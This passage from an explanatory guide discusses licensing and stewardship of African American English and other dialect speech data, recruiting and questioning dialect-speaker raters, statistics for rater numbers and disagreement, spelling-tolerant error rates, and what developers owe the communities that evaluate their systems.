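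Howard's release gives Google broad permission to use the dataset "to improve its own products", which could include a voice assistant that speaks AAE as well as one that understands it. Washington hopes for an assistant that will speak AAE to users who allow it. Speakers who want to be understood in AAE may not want a machine to speak it, so a steward should license the two uses separately.

Howard also decides on new uses of the recordings. According to The Hilltop, researchers already use them to study deepfakes, aiming to tell real voices from fake ones. This may well benefit the contributors, but its purpose differs from speech recognition, and a steward should check that the contributors' consent covers it.

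A steward keeps more control if the licence covers trained models as well as recordings. Before handing anything over, it could ask for:

- a ban on voice cloning and on guessing callers' race, which also applies to any model trained on the recordings
- the error rate for AAE speakers in each new release, measured on recordings that the company has never had
- an end date, after which the company needs a new agreement to train further models
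- a duty to stop using a model if the company trained it in breach of the licence

The last demand, to delete models trained on the recordings, is strict but has a precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A company will resist such a clause for a general model that cost far more than the recordings, but might agree to pay compensation or stop selling one product instead.

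Howard's other source of influence is data Google does not yet have. The team hopes to add more dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States, and Howard could refuse to give the next version to a company that had misused the first. It could also permanently withhold some new recordings from all companies and use them only for tests.

### Three ways to release a dataset

Howard's arrangement is one of three common ones. In an open release, anyone may download the data and, under the most permissive licences, use it for almost anything. A steward can instead restrict access and approve each user. Or the owner can let researchers use the data for free and charge some or all companies.

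| Arrangement | Example | Who may train on the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* | Anyone | Nobody can refuse a harmful use |
| Restricted access | Project Elevate Black Voices | Google and approved HBCU researchers | Outsiders cannot easily check results |
| Fees for some companies | The Esethu licence | Researchers and African companies for free, other companies for a fee | Unlicensed use is hard to detect |

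Because CORAAL, an archive of AAE interviews, is public, Koenecke and colleagues could test commercial speech recognisers on it without asking any company for data. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first resource to let linguists and the general public hear interviews in a range of African American regional accents, and say the lack of similar resources holds back research. Lanehart (2019) hoped CORAAL would lead other linguists to open their collections.

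Some of CORAAL's interviews took place in Washington, D.C., in 1968 and 1969, when nobody could have told the speakers that their recordings might be used to train AI. CORAAL's licence offers some protection by barring commercial use, but no steward reviews each project before it starts.

A large developer can pay willing speakers for their data and then let everyone use it. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on Meta's open-source recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, reports support for new datasets in 11 African languages and for a Mozilla fund that helped over 170 language communities join Common Voice. Open release lets the developer's competitors and critics use the data too, but the speakers can no longer refuse a company access.

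### The Esethu licence

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes open release for treating all users as equally able to benefit. A company with money and computing power can make much more of an open dataset than a small African developer can. But closed commercial datasets may be too expensive for African developers, and outsiders cannot check what they contain.

The lack of a suitable licence can keep data from being released. Rajab and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but did not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would have benefited the people who created the data.

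The Esethu licence has two parts. The first uses the standard terms of a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Anyone may copy and adapt the data for research and other non-commercial purposes if they credit the source, indicate any changes, and release whatever they build from the data on the same terms.

Under the second, a company that wants to use the data commercially must request a separate licence and pay a fee, which African companies do not have to pay. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go towards producing more data in the South African language isiXhosa, or in another African language if the parties agree.

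Unlike speakers who receive royalties through Karya, these speakers therefore get no share of later fees, and they earn more only if the project hires them again. Money from one sale can instead pay many new speakers and enlarge the language's dataset. The people who curated the data remain its stewards, and the published terms do not give isiXhosa speakers a vote on who receives a licence.

Rajab and colleagues tried the licence on ten hours of speech by eight paid speakers. They then trained an existing speech recogniser further on these recordings. In a test on 40 minutes of speech from two of the speakers, its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The data is evidently usable, but the result is not evidence that companies will pay for it.

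They also project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grow by 20% each quarter. Taken at face value, that gives:

first year's fees = 3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

At the original cost per hour, this would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The projection must depend on much cheaper recording or some other assumption, so a dialect project should not base its budget on it.

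### The Kaitiakitanga and Nwulite Obodo licences

Two older licences inspired the Esethu licence. One is the *Kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Its best-known version comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collects Māori-language recordings. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Anyone who wants to use them must ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori.

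Legal scholars and language researchers in Africa developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is Igbo for building up a community. It lets users in Africa and other developing countries work with the data on open terms. Users elsewhere have to agree on a benefit, monetary or not, for the community that supplied the data.

All three licences were written for languages, and their terms fit dialects less well. Te Hiku's licence can refer to a people with recognised rights and shared customs. The two African licences can distinguish local users from foreign ones because most of the companies they are meant to charge are abroad. AAE speakers live in the same country as Google, Apple and Amazon, so a fee for foreign companies would not apply to the main users of their data.

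A licence that waived fees for Black-owned companies could violate American law, which forbids racial discrimination in contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women on this ground. Basing the fee on a company's revenue would be safer. It would also avoid an oddity in the Esethu licence, which would waive the fee for a large South African telephone company but could charge a two-person start-up in Brazil. A revenue-based fee would work equally well for Low German or Swabian.

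### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019. They respond to an earlier set of principles, FAIR, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, but it does not address who gains from the sharing or who may refuse. CARE has four parts:

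- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data, for example through better services or new businesses.
- **Authority to control:** They should have the power to govern data about their people, lands and cultures.
- **Responsibility:** Those who work with the data should build respectful relationships, support Indigenous languages and help communities gain the skills to use the data themselves.
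- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the life of the data, including in future uses.

The CARE principles apply directly to recordings of Aboriginal English made with an Aboriginal community. For AAE and German dialects, no organization could exercise the "authority to control" that CARE requires.

The other three parts are useful for any dialect, and Project Elevate Black Voices has done something towards each. HBCU researchers received the data first, contributors received newsletters, and the guidelines protect people from being traced. Helping a community gain skills takes longer than a recording project. Chase Howard, a student at the university, asked The Hilltop how to make sure "something tangible for students" came out of the project, such as internships working on the technology.

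### Checking results and helping small developers

If only Google and HBCU researchers can use a dataset, a linguist at another university can't repeat their tests, and a small company can't use the data to build an AAE dictation tool. If CORAAL had been restricted in this way, the 2020 comparison of five companies might never have happened. Restricting a dataset can therefore protect companies from embarrassment as well as speakers from misuse.

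A steward can partly avoid this problem by letting outsiders submit a speech recogniser, running it on recordings that never leave the steward's computers, and publishing the error rates. It could also ask some contributors for permission to release their recordings publicly. Ten hours of recordings would be less than 2% of the Howard dataset but enough for a useful first test if the speakers came from several regions.

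Neither measure gives a small developer enough speech to train on. For that, the steward needs to publish an application process, set a deadline for its own replies, and charge small companies low fees. Howard's decision to begin with HBCUs is reasonable because it gives a head start to institutions that technology companies have often overlooked. But it becomes harder to defend each year that other researchers and small companies have no date when they can apply, while one of the world's largest companies already uses the data.

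### Enforcing a licence

Even a fair licence may be hard to enforce, because a company can train on a dataset without permission and outsiders will usually not find out. In some countries, including Japan, copyright law also lets developers train on many works without a licence.

Restricted access makes a licence easier to enforce, because the steward knows who has a copy and every user has signed a contract, which people who download a file from a public website have not. A steward can also test for unlicensed use by releasing some of each speaker's recordings and withholding the rest. If a speech recogniser gets 5% of the words wrong in the released recordings but 15% in similar withheld ones from the same speakers, it has probably trained on the released ones. The steward could use this as evidence in a complaint, though the company might have another explanation and a small steward might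 be unable to afford a lawsuit.

Licences have some value even when enforcement is weak. Large companies have lawyers, reputations and business customers who ask where data came from, so many will pay a modest fee to avoid a dispute. A licence is much less likely to stop a small firm that sells surveillance tools and doesn't care about its reputation. If such a firm could use a recording to do serious harm, the steward should keep the recording private rather than rely on a licence.

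### Holding the steward to account

A steward may also make decisions that the speakers would reject, because holding a dataset does not make an institution the dialect community's representative. Howard has particular reasons to be careful, because Google funded its project and licensing fees would give the university a financial reason to approve companies that some contributors distrust.

Supporters of stewardship can reply that somebody has to decide, and the alternative to Howard was probably a technology company, not a vote of all AAE speakers. Howard also has ties that Google lacks. Flannery says in *AI and HU* that the team held group discussions from the start to hear people's concerns, because it did not want them to feel that researchers were "just taking our data". These are good reasons to choose Howard over Google, but they do not explain why contributors should have no say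 after handing over their recordings.

The 530 contributors are much easier to identify than the whole dialect community, and Howard already writes to them. Howard could publish each request with the reason for the decision, announce a new company's application a month before ruling on it, and let contributors elect some members of the committee that reviews applications. Washington wants a consortium of HBCUs to look after the data eventually, which would prevent one university from deciding alone. Contributors would need seats on the consortium too, since it would otherwise represent only universities.

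## Running an evaluation with dialect speakers as raters

A developer has to find out whether the finished system works for people who speak the dialect. Software can count the wrong words in a transcript, but only someone who knows the dialect can tell whether a chatbot's reply sounds natural or like mockery. Raters' answers depend on how the developer chooses the raters and words the questions.

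### Recruiting and screening raters

Developers often take people's word for how well they know a dialect. Sandoval and colleagues recruited 228 Black Americans to rate machine-written text and required them to be familiar with AAE, as in their survey. Some raters may therefore have known the dialect mainly from relatives, music or social media.

For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) wanted raters who might realistically use a chatbot that speaks AAE. They recruited volunteers with flyers and asked about their history with the dialect. They accepted only people who had grown up with AAE, had used it for at least five years, and still used it frequently in at least three settings, such as with parents, with friends or at work. Questions about habits are harder to answer falsely than "Do you speak AAE?" But after some volunteers dropped out, they had only 12 raters for text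 and eight for speech, all students at one university.

A quiz can help check whether raters speak the dialect they claim. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) had 17 Mechanical Turk workers check image-generation prompts that contained dialect words, such as "whip" for a car in AAE. Each worker first named their own dialect and then judged whether ten sentences were acceptable in it. Only those whose answers matched the dialect they had named could continue. This should catch some people who claim a dialect for the money, but the quiz tested grammar, while the task was about vocabulary. The quiz could also exclude genuine speakers whose teachers taught them that their own sentences were wrong.

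Other recent projects rely on very few people. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. It used two raters for each variety, chosen for self-reported familiarity with it. The paper mentions paying the raters "who were not authors", which suggests that some raters were authors judging their own team's work. Raters did not know which model had written which reply, but an author knows which dialect features the team was aiming for and may look for them.

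*DialectLLM*, which covers nine national varieties of English, used one linguist for each of four varieties and three local people for each of the others. The three Nigerians came from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds, which was sensible in a country with hundreds of languages. In *INDIC-DIALECT*, Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) built a translation test for 11 Indian dialects. Two native speakers of each dialect translated the sentences, and an expert checked their translations.

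| Project | People | How the project chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 228 for AAE | Black Americans familiar with AAE |
| Finch and colleagues | 12 for text, 8 for speech | Questions about daily use of AAE |
| Zhou and colleagues | 17 for five dialects | Self-identification and a grammar quiz |
| Painter and colleagues | 2 per variety | Self-reported familiarity |
| *DialectLLM* | 1 or 3 per variety | Linguists, or local people with relevant experience |
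| Sharma and colleagues | 2 speakers and 1 expert per dialect | Native speakers from the region |

Two or three careful speakers can find obvious errors. For example, the Irish raters in *DialectLLM* pointed out that an earlier system had put the archaic "thou" into Irish English. But so few people cannot show how a community would receive a product, especially if they are all linguists or all students. A developer could have a few experts correct a draft, then ask a larger and more varied group of speakers to judge the result.

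### Writing the questions

Sandoval and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed with six statements about each text:

- It continues the conversation coherently.
- It contains AAE features.
- It sounds like something a Black American would say.
- It sounds like something a White American would say.
- It sounds like someone mocking AAE.
- I would be offended if a chatbot said this.

Raters answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). Asking about dialect features separately from mockery matters because a caricature can be full of genuine features. Painter and colleagues instead asked which of several replies sounded "more dialectal", and a rater could pick a reply as more dialectal and still dislike it.

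The rating guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) make a similar separation. Raters see the start of a real social media post and two machine-written continuations in random order. They choose the one that better keeps the writer's way of talking, judge meaning and flow without regard to dialect, and report any AAE that sounds exaggerated, forced or stereotyped. They ignore capital letters and punctuation. If they don't understand a text, perhaps because they have never heard an expression in it, they tick "Cannot judge" rather than guess.

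A developer also has to decide whose usage raters should judge. *DialectLLM* told its raters to consider how people in their country generally speak, not how they speak themselves. This stops a rater from Dublin from rejecting a word only because it is used in Cork. But it also leads raters to guess about speakers they seldom meet, and those guesses may be stereotypes. It is safer to ask "Would you say this?" and "Have you heard other people say this?" as separate questions. For offence, it only makes sense to ask whether the rater is offended, because nobody can be offended on behalf of a whole country.

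Raters should also say whether a model ought to use a feature that people use. All the raters for *DialectLLM* recognised "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but said a model should not imitate it. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard linguistic database as unsuitable for a model's replies. A developer who asked only whether the features were authentic would have put many of them into the product.

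A chatbot can also insult dialect speakers without using any dialect, by talking down to someone who writes in it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered messages in ten varieties of English, including AAE, Jamaican and Nigerian English. Native speakers of each variety judged the replies and found more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties. Both models are now old, but the procedure is still useful. To repeat it, a developer has to show raters the user's message as well as the reply, because "Let me explain this simply" can be helpful or insulting depending on the question.

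The fairest comparison is between replies to a dialect message and replies to the same message in the standard variety, but translating the message can introduce other differences. The same framework criticises a collection for which crowdworkers "translated" AAE tweets into standard English, because their instructions had them change the vocabulary and make the text more formal. If a chatbot answers the formal version more politely, the reason may be the formality rather than the dialect.

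### Comparing machines with people

If raters give a chatbot's AAE a score of −0.6 for mockery, the developer can't tell whether that is good until the same raters have scored text by real speakers. Sandoval and colleagues therefore mixed human and machine writing and did not tell raters which was which.

Each text opened with a person's words from a CORAAL interview, a collection of AAE tweets or, as a sample of standard English, a National Public Radio interview. The rest was either the same person's own words or a continuation by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. Raters judged only what followed the opening. They gave 8,654 judgments on 1,357 texts, and each average below is based on about 120 of them.

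| Statement and source | Human | GPT | Llama | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features, interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Contains AAE features, tweets | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Sounds Black, interviews | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sounds Black, tweets | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Sounds mocking, interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Sounds mocking, tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
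| Would offend me, interviews | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |
| Would offend me, tweets | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.07 | −0.55 |

Raters gave GPT's text −0.57 for mockery, compared with −0.88 for real AAE from interviews and −1.47 for real standard English from the radio. Raters were thus less sure that any written AAE was sincere, even when a Black American had spoken the words, so GPT's score is less alarming than it looks beside standard English alone.

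Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the interviews and, on average, neither mocking nor offensive, although they had expected the models to do badly. This conclusion fits GPT better than Llama. Raters found Llama's continuations of tweets slightly mocking, and clearly more mocking than the real tweets. A rater also strongly agreed that one Mixtral continuation was mocking. It spelled "I was" as "ah wuz" and ended a sentence with "ya dig?"

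The researchers also gave the models two to five samples of real AAE before each task, because without them all three often ignored the instructions, refused or lost track of the conversation. Few ordinary users would provide samples. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots, and a developer would have to repeat the test.

### Why real tweets scored below GPT

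On average, raters disagreed that the real AAE tweets contained AAE features (−0.57) but agreed that GPT's continuations of such tweets did (0.99). Taken at face value, these ratings mean that GPT's text was more recognisable as AAE than the real tweets.

One explanation is that exaggerated dialect scores well on this question. A text with "finna", "ain't" and a habitual "be" in every line obviously contains AAE features, even if nobody talks like that. When Finch and colleagues told models to use more AAE, raters noticed more dialect but found the replies more offensive and liked them less. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared model and human text, reports that the models' writing tended towards stereotype but was unusually positive in tone. A rater looking for hostility could easily miss a stereotype in such positive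 text.

Painter and colleagues' study is poor evidence that raters dislike exaggerated dialect, although its results seem at first to point that way. The study compared several training methods. In all three varieties, raters most often chose output from a method other than the one that scored highest on the software's measure of dialect features. But when the researchers counted visible dialect markers another way, the highest-scoring method's output had the fewest for two of the three model families, so raters may have been reacting to a lack of noticeable dialect.

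Exaggeration can explain why GPT scored so high, but not why the human tweets scored below zero, which a poor sample of tweets would explain. The radio interviews in standard English scored −0.55 for AAE features, almost the same as the tweets, and raters also doubted that the tweets sounded Black. Sandoval and colleagues cite research showing that some "AAE" on social media comes from people imitating or mocking Black Americans. Even fluent speakers don't use features such as the habitual "be" in every sentence, so a tweet of theirs can contain no distinctive features at all. Unlike the models, the people tweeting had not been told to write AAE.

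The raters' backgrounds may also have favoured GPT, since people who know AAE without speaking it might recognise its best-known features and overlook subtler ones. Readers can't test this from the published results because they don't separate AAE speakers from other raters, and the ethics board allowed only aggregate information about raters.

The sample of tweets is probably the main reason for the negative score, because the match with public radio is hard to explain otherwise. If so, the models' instructions, and perhaps some exaggeration, would account for most of GPT's lead. Trained annotators could check this by counting the features in both sets of texts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* similarly uses human annotation as the standard for testing whether models can detect AAE grammar in interviews. A developer could also replace the statement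 about features with a question that lets raters say there is too much AAE as well as too little: "Does this have too little AAE, too much, or about what you would expect from this person?"

### Text and voice in a chatbot experiment

Finch and colleagues tested whether AAE speakers prefer a chatbot that uses their dialect. They took 100 written conversations about customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship, and had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrite the chatbot's side with a low, medium and high amount of AAE. A tenth version used standard English. Raters judged the chatbot on qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness, and on whether they would want to talk to it.

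In text, the standard version scored best on every quality, with the largest leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Versions with a high amount of AAE scored worst. They differed from the others mainly in respelling words to imitate pronunciation, on average more than three times per turn. The researchers had asked for the language of a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most versions sounded like a young man.

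For speech, however, an African American voice reading the standard wording scored better than a standard American voice reading it, including on warmth, similarity to the rater and the rater's willingness to talk to it, although it was somewhat less clear. With a little AAE added to the wording, the African American voice still scored better than the standard voice on several qualities. Adding a lot of AAE made the chatbot less popular again.

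The gains were modest, and they may not be due to the accent. Finch and colleagues generated each voice from a clip of one person. The African American speaker's clip came from a CORAAL interview and the other speaker's from a collection of audiobook readings, so raters may have preferred the CORAAL speaker's particular voice, or conversational speech over reading. A better test would use several voices of each kind, recorded in the same way and with the speakers' permission for cloning.

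Raters also watched or read finished conversations instead of having their own. Someone may dislike a stranger's chatbot saying "finna" but enjoy it from an assistant they have chosen and set up themselves, or the other way round.

Even so, the experiment gives developers reason to be cautious about stated preferences. In the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, many Black Americans wanted the option of AAE, which might have led a developer to build a text chatbot that writes it. The students' ratings suggest that some of those users would try the option once and turn it off. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the survey respondents also preferred standard English for formal purposes, and most of Finch and colleagues' conversations were with a business, a doctor or a teacher. But the survey didn't include the combination that did best in speech, an African American voice with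 standard wording. Developers can use surveys to decide which versions to try, but they should decide which one to release based on a trial with speakers.

### Setting the number of raters

The right number of raters depends on the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. For a comparison of two average scores, a common rule of thumb is:

ratings per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference that matters)²

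The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. If it is 1.4 points on a scale from −2 to +2, the developer needs about 125 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a point. For the same chance of detecting a quarter of a point, the developer needs about 500 ratings of each version.

Sandoval and colleagues based each average on about 120 ratings, so they could miss differences that matter. Mixtral's continuations of tweets scored 0.59 points higher for mockery than the real tweets, but even this gap was not statistically significant under their test, which they had made stricter because they ran so many comparisons. Finding no significant difference between human and machine text therefore doesn't show that they are equally good.

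The rule also assumes that every rating comes from a different person. Ratings from one person tend to be alike, since some people are harsher than others. If each person rates eight texts and the correlation between their ratings is 0.2, the developer has to divide the total by:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

In that case, 120 ratings from 15 people provide only as much information as one rating each from 50 people. Asking 12 students to read hundreds more conversations would measure those students' taste more precisely but reveal little more about other AAE speakers.

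Finding objections requires several people to judge the same text. Suppose a reply would offend 15% of speakers. If two raters see it, the chance that neither objects is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. If 20 see it, the chance that none objects is 4%. In the Sandoval study, each text received on average just over one answer to each question. That is an efficient way to compare models, but it can hardly show whether people disagree about a particular reply.

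### When raters disagree

Averages can hide objections. Suppose 20 speakers respond to the statement "I would be offended if a chatbot said this". Seventeen disagree (−1) and three strongly agree (+2):

average = (17 × −1 + 3 × 2) ÷ 20 = −0.55

The average makes the reply look fairly safe, although 15% of the speakers strongly object to it. If eleven had answered −1 and nine had answered 0, the average would also have been −0.55, but nobody would have objected. Mixtral's continuations of tweets scored −0.55 for offence in the table above, and a developer can't tell from that average alone which of these situations is closer to the truth. Sandoval and colleagues caution that acceptable averages do not rule out problematic texts.

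A developer should therefore publish the share of raters who chose each answer, and decide before the test what share of strong objections would stop a release. With a threshold of 10%, the reply in the example would fail. The three people who objected should have a chance to explain why. They may have noticed a slur that younger raters didn't recognise, or misread the scale.

Many developers instead take a majority vote and treat the remaining answers as mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested that assumption on social media posts that raters had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decision. The paper measured the overlap between two raters' highlights as:

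overlap = words both highlighted ÷ words either highlighted

Among pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or just offensive, 58.2% had an overlap above one half in the words they highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had evidently noticed the same thing but judged its seriousness differently, so more careful reading would not have made them agree.

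*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes tend to erase the views of marginalised groups in particular. It describes an alternative called "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imagined jury and predicts how its members would judge a text. A developer could compare a jury of AAE speakers with one drawn from all Americans. But the majority on a jury of AAE speakers can still outvote minorities within it, such as older people or those from a small town, and predicting any group's judgments requires enough real ratings from its members.

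Software that predicts raters' answers should also predict how much they disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on sexism in several Arabic dialects, describes tests that compare the predicted spread of answers with the real one. One measure adds up the differences between the predicted and actual percentages for each answer. If 15% of speakers find a reply offensive and the software predicts that none will, its error is 15 points for "offensive" and 15 for "not offensive", or 30 in total. If the same prediction were scored only against the majority answer, it would count as correct.

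Zhou and colleagues required two speakers to approve each prompt, rather than using a majority vote, and 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts failed. This rule suits a test set, where including a bad prompt does more harm than losing a good one. But if each speaker independently recognises a valid prompt 90% of the time, the rule rejects 19% of valid prompts, likely including some with words used in only one region.

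Statistics of agreement need care as well. Cohen's kappa, the best known, adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters check 100 replies for offence and each flags five, but never the same five, they agree on 90 replies. Kappa is −0.05 because it puts the agreement expected by chance at 90.5%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89 for the same answers. AC1 is high because the raters agree that most replies are fine, while kappa is low because they never agree that a reply is offensive. A developer that reports only one of these measures can make the raters seem to agree almost completely or hardly at all, so it should also publish the counts.

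Painter and colleagues report AC1 because of this problem. It averaged 0.44 for Northern British English but only 0.02 for Australian English, so the two Australian raters agreed about as often as chance would predict. The researchers rightly treat the Australian results as tentative. Sharma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 on a 5% sample of their sentences, but their speakers were translating, and kappa is meant for choices from a fixed list. Two people can translate a sentence differently and both be right, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

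### Allowing for different spellings

Speakers can also disagree about spelling without any of them being wrong, which complicates tests of speech recognition. As Hutchinson and colleagues point out, the word error rate compares spellings, so it counts "naive" for "naïve" as a full error. In Aboriginal English, people may write "Blak" or "Black", and both "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are names for the people and Country of the Sydney region.

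If the reference transcript is "that Blak mob live on Gadigal land now" and the system writes "that Black mob live on Cadigal land now", two of the eight words differ, so the error rate is 25%. With a list that accepts both spellings of each word, the error rate is 0%. The second figure is a better measure of recognition because the system recognized every word correctly. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to use such a list in their scoring for Aboriginal English, and to interview community members about how much an exact match with the reference matters to them.

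Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words reduces the penalty for small spelling differences, but also for some real errors. *asr_eval* (2026) notes that it understates mistakes in word endings, which are only a letter or two long. In AAE, "he walk" differs from "he walks" only in the missing "s", which is the dialect feature.

Researchers working on dialectal Arabic introduced another method, in which several people transcribe each recording and the speech recognition system gets credit for matching any of the transcripts. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) explains that this is expensive, and that many words borrowed into Indian languages have five or more spellings. A sentence with three such words could have 125 correct versions, which is too many to write out.

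The notation in *asr_eval* avoids this by listing the alternatives for each word inside a single transcript, such as {Gadigal | Cadigal}. Transcribers can also mark a word as optional, which is better than having software delete every filler before scoring, because some apparent fillers have a meaning. If the software deleted the Aboriginal English tag "unna", the score wouldn't show that the recogniser had left it out.

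A list of accepted spellings can also allow too much. Treating "she been working" as a variant of "she be working" would hide a change of meaning. Writing "Black" for "Blak" matters in a dictated message, even though it is not a hearing error. Fluent speakers should therefore approve every pair on the list, and the developer should publish the error rate with and without the list.

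## What is owed to a community that evaluates the system

After a good evaluation, a developer knows how a group of speakers judged a set of outputs. It still has to decide how much weight those judgments deserve, whether they justify releasing the product, and what it owes the speakers.

### Why a speaker's judgment has authority

The most obvious reason to trust speakers is that they know the dialect. A fluent AAE speaker can tell whether "she be working" fits a sentence, often without being able to state the rule. Speakers therefore have authority on what a sentence means, whether anyone could say it, and to whom.

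Speaking a dialect does not make people good at judging how often its features should occur. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* counted double negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems", in interviews with AAE speakers and in model-generated interviews. Real speakers used them in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences, and GPT-4o mini used them in 23. Yet the raters in the study by Sandoval and colleagues thought that the same model's interview text contained more AAE features than text from real interviews. The two studies prompted the model differently, so both results can be right. But someone who reads eight passages cannot tell that a feature is too rare across thousands of them.

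Raters can miss stereotypes in the same way. The made-up interviews repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs, and basketball as a way out of the neighbourhood. Any one of these stories could be true of somebody, so only a person who reads many of them will notice that the model keeps producing the same story.

Knowledge can even mislead evaluators. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to think a text stated a fact when it did not, because they already knew the fact was true. A fluent speaker may similarly mentally correct a chatbot's garbled sentence without noticing.

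Speakers also know what it is like when a system fails them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a paper on emotion-detection software, has two Black authors who speak AAE, and it draws on its authors' experiences of being misclassified as aggressive. People with such experience are the best judges of which errors matter most. One reason, which the philosopher Nora Berenstain gives in *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), is that people who face a form of oppression can learn about it both first-hand and from others who face it, while outsiders can learn about it only from those who face it.

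This authority does not come from identity alone. Radi (2022), in *Epistemic extortion, between epistemic obligation and political duty*, writes that trans people who are experts on trans issues became experts through long involvement with those issues, not by being trans. Similarly, a Black American who seldom speaks AAE may know well how it feels to hear a company imitate it but be worse than a linguist at spotting a misplaced "be".

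Finally, people have a right to decide about their own words and how a machine speaks to them, whether or not their judgment is correct. Someone may refuse to let a chatbot address them in AAE even if its AAE is flawless and harmless. They need no expertise and don't have to give a reason. But this right does not let them decide for everyone who speaks the dialect. That would require a body with authority over all AAE speakers, which does not exist.

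A developer makes a mistake when it uses one kind of authority to answer a question that requires another. If a linguist who speaks AAE confirmed that a chatbot's grammar was right, the developer still wouldn't know whether AAE speakers want the chatbot.

### From good ratings to permission

A good rating shows that some raters found some outputs acceptable. Evaluators seldom ask raters whether the company may release the product, so the company cannot treat the scores as consent.

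Sandoval and colleagues come close to taking this step. They found that the models' AAE was, on average, neither mocking nor offensive, and they argue that AAE in popular products would represent Black Americans better, promote inclusion and improve service. They believe "these gains would outweigh the risks", and their results suggest that Black Americans in general would agree.

Their study did not measure these gains, because raters judged how a text sounded, not whether a chatbot served them better. *Not Like Us, Hunty* came closer to testing this. AAE speakers watched short videos and answered hard questions about them, with suggestions from one agent that used AAE and another that used standard English. The AAE phrases were checked for authenticity beforehand, and at least four out of five checkers recognised each one as AAE. Yet the 399 participants who noticed that the agent was using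 AAE trusted the standard English agent more, found it less frustrating, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often.

The experiment shows that sounding authentic is not enough to make AAE output beneficial. It doesn't rule out benefits, because the differences were small (0.19 standard deviations for trust) and factual questions may suit standard English better than casual chat does.

The risks are just as hard to read from average ratings, because the worst outputs may be rare. If raters check a random sample of outputs and object to none, a common rule gives the highest rate of bad outputs that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

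highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of outputs checked

If community evaluators object to none of 120 outputs, up to 2.5% of all outputs could still be objectionable. At that rate, a chatbot that wrote a million replies a day in AAE would produce 25,000 objectionable ones. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 outputs without an objection.

Other risks depend on who uses the system. A model that writes convincing AAE makes it easier to run fake accounts that pose as Black Americans, so a high authenticity score can mean greater risk. The people these accounts deceive or discredit may never have used the chatbot. To say that gains "outweigh" risks is to weigh benefits to some people against harms to others.

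Sandoval and colleagues also expect the models' AAE to improve as more Black Americans use AAE with them and so help train them. For that to happen, users must write AAE to a machine, and many code-switch instead. The company must also train on their conversations, and it should ask for separate consent to do so.

Sandoval and colleagues present their conclusion as an opinion and attach conditions, including safeguards against offensive text and freedom for users to choose. With those conditions, their evidence supports a limited trial of optional AAE among speakers who ask for it, but not turning AAE on by default. The people in such a trial can consent for themselves, which raters cannot do for future users.

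### The burden of explaining

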